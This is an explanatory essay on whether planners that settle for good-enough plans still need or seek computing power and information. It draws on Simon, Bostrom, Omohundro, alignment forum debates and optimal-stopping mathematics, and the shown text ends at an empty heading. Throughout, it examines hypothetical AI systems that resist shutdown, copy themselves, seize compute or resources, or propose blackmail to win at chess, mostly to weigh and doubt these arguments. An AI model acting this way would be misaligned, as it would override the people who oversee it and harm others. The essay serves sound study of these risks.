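# The demand for computation and information in planners that seek good-enough plans

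## The claim and the terms it needs

A planner is a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible courses of action, and uses those predictions to choose among them. Route-finding software, chess programs, human dispatchers and AI agents that write and run their own code are all planners. Planning requires compute, which means processing power and running time, and information about the part of the world where the plan has to work. Economists and operations researchers have studied these requirements since the middle of the twentieth century. Writers on AI safety took up the subject later because they want to know whether an AI system with a modest goal would still have reason to gather computing power and data.

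Suppose a firm asks an agent for a delivery schedule for tomorrow that works with 95% probability, meaning that on 19 out of 20 days like tomorrow, every parcel would arrive within the promised hours. The schedule doesn't need to use the shortest or cheapest route, but finding it still takes a good deal of work. A van can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 quintillion different orders (20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1), and if the promised hours are tight, most of those orders will miss them for at least one customer. To find a good order, the agent needs travel times, unloading times and some idea of how often the ring road jams, and it must compute the probability of success for each order it considers. It stops when it finds a schedule that it estimates has at least a 95% chance of working.

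The claim generalises from cases like this one. An agent with a modest goal still has to find a plan that meets it, and in a complex domain that takes search, knowledge and compute, whether the goal is to store vaccines safely or to make 32 paperclips. Agents with unrelated goals therefore share a need for these resources. Some writers conclude that planning puts even agents that do not maximise under pressure to acquire computing power and information, a pressure familiar from arguments about agents that do. If they are right, giving an AI system a modest goal removes less of the danger than it seems to. The weak point is the inference that an agent will acquire more resources because it needs some, and several of the terms below distinguish needing resources from acquiring more.

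### Goals, convergence and the acceptable share

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. For the delivery agent, on-time parcels are the final goal and good traffic data is an instrumental one. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. The standard statement, in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom built on earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro.

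Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on an AI alignment reference site, offers a more exact test. It divides all possible strategies into those that include some step X and those that do not. X is convergent if the best strategy the agent can find includes X for the great majority of goals (the article sets an admittedly arbitrary threshold of 90%). This is a claim about the default case, so particular goals can be exceptions. Showing that X would help is not enough, because a better strategy may leave it out. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 ticket from another seller. Arbital adds that an agent will not see more computing power as worth getting unless it understands that it is itself a program that does better with more resources, or its training has rewarded policies that had the same effect.

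This test is hard to apply to modest agents because it depends on what the *best* strategy for each goal contains, and an agent that settles for good enough does not select the best strategy. Any convergence among such agents has to appear in how they search for a plan, since the plan they accept could be almost any that is good enough. Convergence is also disputed for agents in general. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper, considers a weaker sense of the word, in which a means is convergent if an agent with unknown desires is more likely to choose it than some of the alternatives. It concludes that most of Bostrom's candidates fail even this weaker test, and gives no better than even odds that an agent with randomly selected desires would choose to promote its own cognitive enhancement or acquire resources.

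The aspiration level is the standard a plan must reach to count as good enough, which for the delivery agent is a 95% chance of working. The acceptable share, written p, is the fraction of candidate plans that reach that standard. If one candidate schedule in a thousand reaches it, p is 0.001, and an agent that drew candidates at random and could check each one would examine about a thousand on average to find an acceptable one. Raising the aspiration level either lowers p or leaves it unchanged. The share also depends on how the candidates are generated. A dispatcher who groups the stops by neighbourhood before ordering them has a much higher p than one who orders them at random.

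### Where satisficing comes from

The idea of stopping at a good-enough option comes from Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out to replace the textbook "economic man", who knows his alternatives and can compute which is best, with a chooser whose knowledge and computing capacity are limited. In the simplest version, the chooser rates each outcome satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the aspiration level is the line between them. Someone selling a house might set the level at $15,000 and take the first offer that reaches it. In a harder problem, the chooser identifies some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action that can lead only to those outcomes, and gathers information only about the part of the problem that this search involves. Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in a second paper in 1956.

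Simon introduced satisficing to economics as a way to cope with too little computing capacity. He tried the procedure on two middle-game chess positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows roughly 10^24 legal variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 in each position. Two positions and a rough estimate are thin evidence for how much satisficing reduces computation in general. Still, anyone who argues that satisficing planners need a lot of compute has to account for its original purpose.

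But the saving depended on the player recognising a clearly won position on sight, which requires stored information. Simon noted that the method works only if such positions make up a decent part of all the won ones. Two decades later, his *From substantive to procedural rationality* reported that psychologists had since found that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move. They can look at so few because years of study have given them a large memory of familiar patterns and of what to do about them.

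Simon also argues in that later essay that choosing is itself work, and the whole claim rests on this point. He separates substantive rationality (whether the action is right for the goal) from procedural rationality (whether the agent reached it by a sensible process). His example, which is close to the delivery problem, is a travelling salesman who has to visit a list of cities by the shortest tour. Listing every tour would find the shortest one, but no computer could get through them all for a list of any substantial size. Advice to take the shortest tour is useless to someone who cannot find it, so the theory has to be about procedures that find good tours with acceptable effort. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the research that followed, lists scheduling and itinerary problems among the tasks that are intractable in this sense.

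Formulas exist for working out how much searching is worthwhile, but using them takes information and computation too. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, pointed out that an agent would need to estimate the marginal costs and returns of search, in a situation already too complicated for it to optimise. In the house sale, a seller who wants the *optimal* acceptance price needs almost complete information about the offers that later periods will bring, while a seller with a fixed price in mind needs none of it. Artinger and colleagues find that two largely separate lines of research have grown from the disagreement over whether an agent can work out the best point to stop searching. One models satisficing as a form of optimisation, in settings where the options and their probabilities are known. The other studies settings where nobody can determine the optimum and where satisficing rules sometimes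 beat more complex ones.

A satisficer's demand for resources depends heavily on what it does when no option passes. Simon allowed the chooser either to lower its aspiration level until something satisfies it or to widen the set of alternatives it considers. He called an organism more persistent the more it relies on widening the set. If the delivery agent can report that the best schedule it found works with 91% probability, its demand for compute has a ceiling. If it must reach 95% and cannot give up, its search can grow without any obvious limit. The claim of convergence is strongest for persistent planners and much weaker for the humans Simon had in mind, whose standards fall in harsh conditions.

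### Two agents that share a name

Writers on AI often use "satisficer" for two agents that behave differently. A plan satisficer stops at the first plan it estimates to be good enough. A bounded-goal maximiser has a goal it can meet in full, such as 32 paperclips, but maximises the probability of meeting it. Even with 32 paperclips on the table, the maximiser may have miscounted, so a recount or a better camera would raise that probability slightly. Arbital gives an extreme example, an agent whose only purpose is to keep a single button pressed. For any plan that keeps the button pressed with probability 0.999…, another plan raises the probability to 0.9999… by using up the mass-energy of one more star.

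The delivery request shows how easily a plan satisficer can turn into a maximiser. "Find a schedule that works with 95% probability" is an instruction for a plan satisficer. If the request is instead "Deliver tomorrow's parcels on time" and the agent maximises the probability of success, it will continue past 95% towards 99.9%, perhaps by using spare vans and a live traffic feed. The first request can also go wrong, more subtly, if the agent takes "have a schedule that really does reach 95%" as its goal and maximises the probability of achieving that. It will then keep checking its estimate for as long as anyone lets it.

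The ordinary case for convergence covers the bounded-goal maximiser, because more resources always help it a little. A separate argument about planning is needed only for the plan satisficer, whose demand ends when it has an acceptable plan. Arbital describes an agent that would probably take only the minimum its task requires. This agent is penalised for its impact on the world, and its task can be completed with bounded effort within a bounded region. The article treats it as a special case that engineers would have to build on purpose. The minimum may still be large if p is very small.

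Simon's own satisficer fits neither description perfectly. Simon (1996) wrote in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that real economic actors accept good enough "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". Such an actor might well raise its standard if given a faster computer, whereas an AI system built to accept 95% would not. The two behave alike while resources are short but behave differently when more become available, which is the situation the convergence claim is about.

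### Finding, checking and preparing

Finding a plan means producing candidates until one looks acceptable, and the work this takes depends on p. Checking a plan means establishing that it works. Simon's chess player does both. White picks a move that seems to lead to a won position, then goes through Black's replies and drops the move if one of them spoils it. Checking can easily be more demanding than finding. A dispatcher can write a plausible schedule in a minute, but may need months of records to know whether it fails one day in twenty or one day in ten.

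In Simon's model, a chooser needs no more information once it has found an action whose every possible outcome is satisfactory. Nothing else it could learn would improve the choice, because it is already certain that the outcome will be satisfactory. An agent that only estimates its chances still has some doubt after a successful search, so its stopping rule (the rule for when to stop searching and act) must include a limit on how much doubt is tolerable.

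Preparing means using resources now to plan better later. Simon's list of ways people respond to uncertainty includes improving the data behind their forecasts, obtaining new data and improving the forecasting models. The 1955 paper already allowed for this by dividing the pay-off into what the chooser gets immediately and the position it is left in for future choices, much as a household both consumes and saves. The delivery agent does not need a traffic model of the whole region to plan tomorrow's deliveries, but the model may be worth building if the agent expects to write a schedule every day for five years.

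Preparation is the only one of these sources of demand without a natural end, because no single acceptable plan completes it. A large demand for preparation also assumes that the agent has long-term goals or expects many tasks. An agent whose goal covers only tomorrow's parcels has no reason to prepare for the day after, however complex the domain.

### From need to acquisition

Suppose the firm gives its agent ten minutes on one server. The agent is using compute if it spends the ten minutes searching. It would benefit from more if it has found nothing by then and an eleventh minute would turn up an acceptable schedule. It is acting to acquire more only if it rents a second server or copies itself onto one. Simon made much the same distinction in 1955, when he wrote that how an organism should behave within its limits "is distinct from the question of how its capabilities could be increased".

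An argument that runs from modest goals to the pursuit of resources has to establish each of the following:

- Finding, checking or preparing an acceptable plan takes compute and information. Hardly anyone disputes this, though the amounts vary enormously.
- The agent would do better, by its own standard, with more than it has. For a plan satisficer that already holds an acceptable schedule and has no later tasks, this is false.
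- The agent's model of the world, or its training, connects more compute or information with success.
- Acquiring more beats the alternatives open to the agent. It could lower its standard, report that it found nothing, or ask the firm for more time. It could also plan in a simplified model of the world, which Simon counted as a form of satisficing in its own right.
- All of this holds for a wide range of goals. Otherwise it is a fact about delivery vans.

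Different kinds of evidence bear on different items in this list. Results from complexity theory and statistics can establish how much computation and information an acceptable plan requires, but even a very large requirement doesn't establish that any agent would try to meet it. Decision theory addresses whether acquiring more would leave the agent better off on balance, and theorems about power-seeking address how widely the result holds across goals. Experiments on stopping show whether people and AI models settle for good enough in practice. Incidents in which AI agents took resources that nobody gave them are direct evidence of acquisition, but an incident alone is not enough to determine whether the agent was a plan satisficer or was maximising something.

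## Thought experiments and informal arguments

### A machine that needs a proof

Most of the early arguments that AI systems would gather computing power are short stories about one machine with one goal. In one of the best known, a machine trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, finds its computers too slow and takes over the Earth's resources to build more. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a version in which the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Writers usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, but the entry names him only as a possible source.

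Minsky seems to have made a similar point about chess. Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired (Drexler 2018, *Reframing Superintelligence*), has recalled a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky remarked that an infant learns language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the universe's resources into computers.

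Spelled out, the argument about the Riemann hypothesis runs:

- The machine's only goal is to settle the hypothesis.
- It cannot find a proof or a counterexample with the computers it has.
- More computers would make success likelier or quicker.
- Nothing else that it values counts against taking them.
- Therefore it takes as many as it can get.

The demand for computation here comes from searching for a proof. Checking adds little, because a computer can quickly verify a proof with every step written out, and one valid proof completes the goal. Until it found a proof, a plan satisficer would need as much computing power as a maximiser. For that reason, the story fits the claim about modest agents better than the more famous paperclip stories do.

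Minsky's story gives the machine very few ways to stop. The machine cannot give up, so it behaves like the most persistent of Simon's choosers, and if the hypothesis is true but doesn't follow from the machine's axioms, the search never ends. The story also assumes that the machine needs more computers, when it might need a new idea instead. The chess version depends heavily on the demand for perfect play, which is the highest aspiration level the game allows. Beating any human player is a lower aspiration, and an ordinary laptop can already do it.

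### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) also used chess to argue that even a harmless-looking goal can be dangerous. He wrote that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues more briefly that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when switched off.

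The same argument applies to compute. If the robot's goal is to play good chess and more processing power improves its play, it should try to get more processing power. A later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), counts information among the things such systems will try to acquire, by trading, spying, breaking in or fitting better sensors. The 2008 paper already included a drive to use resources efficiently, which the later version illustrates with a chess robot that would seek to improve its search algorithms. The argument therefore covers both finding a plan (faster search) and preparing to plan (better data and methods).

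The argument is weak where it moves from "this would help" to "the robot should do it". That move is reasonable for a robot that wants to play the strongest chess it can, but a robot that only has to beat the members of a local club, and already does, gains nothing from another processor. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a similar gap in Bostrom's statement of convergence and separates three claims that other writers tend to treat as one. The first is that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that many agents would pursue those means, and the third, the strongest, is that they would do so far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness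 and the rule of law. He is writing about power in general, but the point also applies to compute, since an agent can need a second server and still not take it because somebody else is using it.

Chess programs give the argument little support. They have played better than any human for many years, and there is no well-known case of one shutting down other programs on its computer to free up processing power. This is probably because a chess program models only the board and pieces, not the computer it runs on. It therefore does not meet Arbital's condition that an agent must understand that it is a program which does better with more resources. An agent that writes and runs its own code does have the computer in its model, so chess programs are weak evidence about how it would act.

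Omohundro allowed for exceptions by defining drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return even though most people have good instrumental reasons to do it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists, under "pathological cases", an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and another that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. These are odd final goals, but a milder version is practical. The delivery firm could add a small penalty for computation to its agent's objective.

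### Bostrom's reasons to want less

In his own argument about thinking and knowledge, Bostrom takes more account of the resources they require. Better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its final goals, so many kinds of agent will want to improve their reasoning. They will also want many kinds of information, for similar reasons. This argument is mainly about preparing, although better reasoning would also speed up finding and checking.

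The argument about information has some mathematics behind it. Bostrom gives the usual definition of the value of a piece of information, which is the expected result of the best decision made with it minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. In the standard model this value is never negative because, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains, an agent that receives free information can still act exactly as it would have without it. But the value is zero if the information will never change a decision. If the delivery agent would send out the same schedule whatever tomorrow's weather forecast was, it has no reason to look at it.

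Bostrom accepts that an agent might prefer to have less knowledge and intelligence, because both take time and effort to acquire and use up storage and processing. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for its own knowledge. Some agents also won't bother to remove the inconsistencies in their beliefs. A bookmaker could exploit them with a set of bets that guaranteed the agent a loss, but an agent that never bets need not make the effort to remove them.

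Bostrom's best example is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. The sea squirt behaves much like a plan satisficer with no later tasks. It needed a brain to find an acceptable rock, but once attached, it needs less information processing than that brain can provide.

Bostrom expects an agent to place a *very* high value on cognitive enhancement in one special situation, when its final goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. An agent with a modest goal does not meet the first condition.

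Bostrom is less restrained about material resources. He argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, because it could use the material to build computers that calculate better ways of using what it has at home, and to strengthen its defences. This assumes that acquiring the resources takes very little effort. A probe that copies itself could colonise a large part of the observable universe after a single launch, so even marginal gains would justify sending it. Bostrom accepts that acquisition may not be worthwhile where it takes a lot of effort or where competitors already hold the resources. The argument also assumes an agent that prefers a slightly better use of its planet to a good one. A plan satisficer whose planet was in acceptable order, and which was confident that it would stay so, would have no use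 for the probe, however little effort the launch took.

### Thirty-two paperclips and the other things an agent could do

The maximiser that keeps checking its 32 paperclips comes from a footnote to the same paper. Bostrom's argument runs:

- The only thing the agent values is that there are 32 paperclips that meet the specification.
- It can never be completely certain that there are.
- Each further test makes success slightly more probable, because the agent can correct any mistake that it finds.
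- No other action open to it has a higher expected utility.
- Therefore it goes on testing, and goes on acquiring resources to test with.

Bostrom states the condition about other actions himself, and concedes that the returns to testing fall steeply. If each test means losing something the agent cares about, the agent will stop when the expected gain from the next test is smaller than that loss. People don't recount paperclips forever because they have other things to do. A single-minded agent may have a similar reason to stop if its goal repeats. Suppose it must make ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the world's computers to recount this year's batch might provoke people into fighting back, which is a much greater threat to next year's batch than an error that remains after a thousand recounts.

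Deadlines can also help, depending on how they are worded. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes from a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, lists short time horizons among the features that should make long-term investment in infrastructure or intelligence less attractive. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to improve its own mind first, since that would delay the milk. But once the milk has arrived, the agent is free to spend the rest of time checking that it did, and to fetch another quart if it finds a mistake. A goal of delivering the milk "within the next ten minutes" removes the reason to keep checking, because after ten minutes the agent can no longer affect whether it succeeded.

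None of this applies to a plan satisficer, which would stop testing at its aspiration level even if further tests were free.

### Planning to plan better

In 2021 Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo tried to reduce all these convergent goals to one. Their post *P₂B* (a recursive acronym for "Plan to P₂B Better") proposes that every familiar convergent goal is a way to get more or better planning towards the goal one already has. A planner can improve the planners that share its goal, including itself, with new data or faster algorithms. It can also give them better options, such as more money or a better location, or increase their number by recruiting helpers and building successors. Under this proposal, self-preservation keeps a planner in existence, and acquiring resources makes one more effective.

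The reasoning behind this starts with a planner that sees no obvious action to achieve its goal. It can still leave the problem to someone better placed, usually its own future self, and act now to improve that future self's position. In the post's most everyday example, a person walking through a building glances up from a phone and, a moment later, knows where the door handle is and can plan how to grab it. Similarly, the delivery agent downloads a list of roadworks before it starts on any routes.

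In P₂B, the demand for computation and information comes from preparing, and the argument does not require a maximiser. A plan satisficer that has not yet found an acceptable plan has as much reason as a maximiser to improve its position. P₂B is therefore closer than Bostrom's paperclip example to the claim that convergence returns at the level of planning, though how much it proves depends on how well it holds up against three objections.

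One objection is that the thesis is true by definition. Kumar and Kokotajlo more or less agree. They count carrying out a plan as part of planning, along with any rules of thumb that give similar results, and they defend P₂B as a useful way to think about agency rather than as a discovery. But this means P₂B can't serve as evidence about how much compute it takes to search for a plan. Under their definition, buying a second van makes the delivery agent a better planner because its later plans can use two vans, even though the van doesn't improve its ability to search. One commenter points out that the description could just as well be reversed, with better planning as a means of getting more out of one's resources.

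Another objection is that an agent that always improved its planning would never deliver a parcel. Kumar and Kokotajlo reply that a planner should take any obvious action that leads directly to the goal. For modest goals this is a fairly strict stopping rule, since an agent with an acceptable schedule should send out the vans. The rule is hard to reconcile with a stronger statement in the comments, apparently from one of the two authors, that the best way to achieve almost any goal is to work mostly on P₂B and think about the goal itself only occasionally. That may be good advice for curing cancer, but it is poor advice for delivering parcels by tomorrow evening.

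The post identifies a way the stopping rule can fail. Working out the consequences of every action takes a lot of computation, so real agents use rules of thumb, and an agent can come to pursue a rule such as "acquire money" for its own sake. Kumar and Kokotajlo credit Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, with observing that training could produce systems with final goals of power, survival and learning, because those things are useful in a wide range of environments. Such an agent would keep seeking resources after its task was done, because its goal would no longer be modest, whatever task its owners had set it.

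The hardest case for P₂B is a commenter's example of an optimal policy stored as a lookup table, which lists the best action for every situation the agent could meet. The table does no planning, so it has no planning to improve. Yet optimal policies tend to seek power (this has been proved for simplified model worlds), and storing a policy as a table doesn't change its actions. Another commenter answers that under the post's definition anything that acts like a planner is a planner, and that the table improves its planning whenever it takes an action that will help it later. This answer keeps P₂B true only by widening "planning" to cover everything useful, which was the complaint about definitions.

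*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe players that play identically. One searches through the possible continuations before each move, and the other reads its moves from a table. If someone then changes the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays perfectly, but the table plays terribly. The table needs no search during play because somebody did the searching in advance, and that search has to be redone when the rules change. So the commenter is right that an agent can seek power without needing any compute to plan. Money and vans help an agent act as well as think, and only their use for thinking supports a separate argument about planning.

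### What working plans contain

The alignment researcher John Wentworth starts his argument from the plans instead of the agent. It appears in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the LessWrong writer Raemon's partly fictionalised account of a real conversation. The participants were trying to understand a disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky, who had discussed the difficulty of alignment in a long series of published chats.

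Wentworth imagines ranking all possible plans for curing cancer by how likely each is to work, before any agent has chosen one.

- Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because hard things take resources to do.
- Most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to human values. Those values are complicated, and a plan that nobody has fitted to them is unlikely to respect them by luck.
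- Therefore a search for a plan that works will probably return one that acquires resources in a harmful way.

The conclusion applies even to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Wentworth suspects that many people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. He thinks the space of plans is so large that nearly all of them fail, and that most of the few that work involve seeking power. Raemon's optimistic researcher hopes to inspect the plans and throw out the unfriendly ones, but would have to recognise them and read a great many plans before reaching a good one. Wentworth thinks the problem lies in the search itself rather than in the AI that makes the decisions.

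Wentworth claims that working plans contain resource acquisition. This is independent of whether searching for them takes a lot of resources. A chess program may examine millions of positions to find a plan made up only of moves, while "Raise ten billion dollars and hire every good oncologist" takes no time to think of and involves a huge amount of acquisition. The dialogue directly supports the claim about what plans contain, but its only remark about the resources needed for search is that the space of plans is exponentially large. Neither claim implies that the searcher itself will go after resources. An oracle with a fixed amount of compute could print a plan for taking over the world's laboratories without having acquired anything.

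A plan satisficer takes the first plan that passes, so it will tend to get whatever most passing plans contain. That depends on how the candidates are generated, as does the share of them that is acceptable, and nobody has counted the possible plans for curing cancer to see what most of them contain. Wentworth's reason for expecting unfriendly plans is strongest when candidates are drawn roughly at random from all possible plans. A system that learned to plan from human writing would probably begin with grant applications and clinical trials, which also acquire resources, but by methods that people already accept.

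The most probing reply comes from a commenter who is presumably Ngo himself, since he refers to where "Eliezer and I" disagree. He asks what happens if every mention of curing cancer is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", "write a Shakespeare-level poem" or "solve the Riemann hypothesis". The argument keeps exactly the same structure, but it plainly fails for chess and very likely fails for the poem. He guesses that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, which amounts to doubting Minsky's story, but he grants that it might succeed for "take over the galaxy". The conclusion must therefore depend on some fact about curing cancer that isn't stated in the argument, and he asks what that fact is.

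Another commenter suggests that a task's danger depends on how hard it is and how entangled it is with the outside world. Playing chess is easy and isolated, proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a billion-dollar company is both hard and entangled. A commenter who is presumably Ngo finds this sensible but asks why tasks should become dangerous at that level of difficulty rather than at half or twice that, and nobody gives him a number.

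Several people argue that even chess is dangerous if the agent playing it is strong enough. One says that if the oracle ranks plans purely by their chance of success, it may recommend asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that his opponent knew about an affair, and would lose on purpose. Another says that if he were told to win at chess, he would get hold of the program Stockfish rather than learn the game. The reply is that a highly capable, highly agentic system will misbehave on almost any task, so we learn little about a particular task from its misbehaviour. The danger of a task depends on how agentic the *first* system able to do it has to be. Natural selection strongly favoured agency in humans but hardly favoured skill at chess or mathematics, so machines much less agentic than people might still beat them at a lot of intellectual work.

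The commenter who would reach for Stockfish concedes that if he had enough resources for a problem and could see a path to a solution, he would just solve it and look no further. He doubts that this happens often for "anything really worth doing". The remaining disagreement about modest agents is over how many resources a task takes and how many the agent starts with. The blackmail plan, by contrast, beats ordinary good chess only if the oracle must offer the plan most likely to succeed. A satisficer could stop at a strong opening and a plan to think again next move.

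### Shared subtasks, and how much is enough

Some alignment researchers go further and argue that general intelligence is possible only because of instrumental convergence. They begin with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all algorithms do equally well when averaged over all conceivable tasks. For example, for every test that gives an arithmetic program a point per right answer, there is a conceivable test that takes a point away. Tests that penalize right answers are rare in the real world, and real tasks share subtasks, so a system that is good at those subtasks can be good at many tasks.

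Getting and keeping resources is one of those shared subtasks, as are more abstract operations such as multiplying large matrices. According to this argument, a generally capable system will therefore be good at acquiring resources, and people will want it to be, for the same reason that they prefer a program that can classify images in general to one that can classify only a single image. An AI that could earn money by itself, for example, would be more useful than one that couldn't. On this view, the convergent behaviour is what makes AI useful, so engineers should try to steer it towards good ends rather than remove it.

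The demand here comes mostly from preparation, since the argument is about investing in abilities that many later tasks will use. The argument is fairly convincing as a claim about ability, but an agent can be good at acquiring resources without acquiring them whenever it has the chance. One critic gave the example of factoring large integers and winning at Go, two tasks that seem to have no subgoals in common. A defender correctly replied that both take a lot of computing power, and the claim about planners generalises from this need. But the critic had imagined an algorithm that does both tasks on a machine with nothing outside it to acquire, so the algorithm could not try to get more computing power even though both tasks require it.

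Another reply is that useful systems must seek some resources, but that this doesn't justify seeking ever more. Building working nanotechnology would take experiments and simulations, and so laboratories, materials and computers. An unrestrained search for the most reliable plan might go much further and find one that turns the whole planet into computers, or kills everyone so that nobody can interfere. These extra steps would raise the chance of success, because human interference is a real obstacle. But people don't need that increase, and would much prefer an AI that lets them switch it off halfway through. Similarly, the delivery firm will happily pay for a traffic feed and ten minutes on a server, but it doesn't want an agent that takes over the payroll computers to get from 95% to 96%.

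## Decision theory: when further search is worth its cost

An agent that maximises its chance of success gains something by raising that chance from 95% to 96%, but the gain may not be worth a second server. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, compares the benefit of further search with its cost by measuring both on the same scale. A plan satisficer and an agent that weighs the cost of each step demand quite different amounts of compute, and the difference is largest when compute is nearly free.

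### Drawing until a plan passes

If an agent draws candidate plans at random, can tell at once whether each is acceptable, and stops at the first that is, it makes E = 1/p draws on average, where p is the probability that a draw is acceptable. The agent always makes one draw. With probability 1 − p that draw fails and leaves the agent where it started, with another E draws to make on average, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If one plan in a million is acceptable, the agent needs a million draws on average.

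If each independent draw has probability p of yielding an acceptable plan, the chance that n draws all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). An agent that accepts a probability δ of finding nothing therefore needs about ln(1/δ)/p draws, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so with p at one in a million the agent needs about three million draws. For 99.9% confidence it needs about 6.9 million. This 50-fold reduction in the chance of failure slightly more than doubles the search, whereas a higher standard that makes acceptable plans 50 times rarer multiplies it by 50.

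If the agent knows p, failed draws don't shorten the search it expects to have left. An agent that expected to need a million draws at the start still expects to need another million after a million failures. If the agent is unsure of p, a long run of failures lengthens the expected remaining search, because it is evidence that acceptable plans are rarer than the agent thought.

If an acceptable plan is worth 1, and each draw costs c and has probability p of being acceptable, the search costs c/p on average, so it is worth starting only if c is less than p. When one schedule in a thousand is acceptable, the delivery agent should search if a draw costs less than a thousandth of what a day of successful deliveries is worth. Failures don't change the agent's prospects if it knows p, so a search that was worth starting is worth continuing until it succeeds.

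All of this assumes that the searcher learns nothing from its failures. A planner that can tell why a schedule failed will usually need far fewer attempts.

### The ticket machine

An agent only has to decide whether to search if plans are either acceptable or worthless, but if they vary in quality, it also has to decide how good a plan must be. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment) models this decision with a machine that sells tickets for a fixed fee each. Each ticket carries a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many tickets as they like, but when they cash out, the machine pays only for the highest. The tickets represent candidate plans, and the fee represents the compute needed to produce and evaluate each one.

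Suppose the best ticket so far is worth m and the fee is c. The next ticket beats m with probability 1 − m, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − m)/2. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore (1 − m)²/2. The player should keep buying while this is more than c, and stop once m is above 1 − √(2c). The expected gain shrinks as m rises, so a player who shouldn't buy one more ticket shouldn't buy several more either. If the fee is more than half the top prize, even the first ticket isn't worth buying.

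Economists know this as a search problem. In 1961, George Stigler asked how many sellers a buyer should canvass if the number is fixed in advance. In John McCall's 1970 model, an unemployed worker sees wage offers one at a time and takes the first that reaches a "reservation wage", which depends on what it costs to keep looking. The ticket machine is essentially McCall's problem with plans in place of jobs. Ferguson's *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter, derives the same level of 1 − √(2c) for someone who sells a house and pays c for each offer. The rule stays the same whether or not the seller can go back to an earlier offer, because a seller who follows it never wants to. The level also equals the amount the seller can expect to keep after paying for the search.

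At a fee of 0.02, the player should stop at the first ticket worth at least 0.8. One ticket in five is that good, so the player buys 5 on average. At a fee of 0.0002, the player should hold out for 0.98, which takes 50 tickets on average. A plan satisficer with its aspiration level fixed at 0.8 buys 5 on average at either fee. The table also shows a much higher fee.

| Fee per ticket | Optimiser's level | Optimiser's average purchases | Optimiser's average spending | Satisficer's average purchases | Satisficer's average spending |
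|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 5 | 1.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.001 |

When compute becomes a hundred times cheaper, the optimiser uses ten times as much, while the satisficer uses no more than before. As a result, at the lowest fee the satisficer's ticket is worth about 0.9 on average, compared with 0.98 for the optimiser's. At the highest fee, however, the satisficer uses too much compute, spending 1.60 to get a ticket worth 0.9 on average. A fixed aspiration level keeps the demand for compute from growing as compute gets cheaper, but it doesn't guarantee that the demand is small.

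The tenfold increase depends on how quality varies among the plans. Ferguson's general rule is to set the level so that the average amount by which the next draw exceeds it (counting zero when it falls short) equals the cost of the draw. Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that better plans get steadily rarer but there is no upper limit. The optimiser then makes 1/c draws on average, which is 50 at the middle fee and 5,000 at the lowest, and its total spending stays the same. But with all-or-nothing plans, it makes 1/p draws on average at any fee below p, as a satisficer does. So a lower fee makes an optimiser search much longer only if the rare plans are a good deal better than the common ones.

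A limit on the number of tickets works differently from a fee. An optimiser with 1,000 free tickets will print them all unless one is a perfect 1, because another ticket can only help. The satisficer will still stop after about 5. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) credits Moser with an older version of the problem, in which the player has a limited number of draws and can't return to an earlier one. The player does best by lowering the standard as the draws run out, holding out for 0.625 with two draws left after the current one and for 0.5 with one left. This resembles the falling aspiration level that Simon described, but here it results from maximising.

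### Two reasons for stopping

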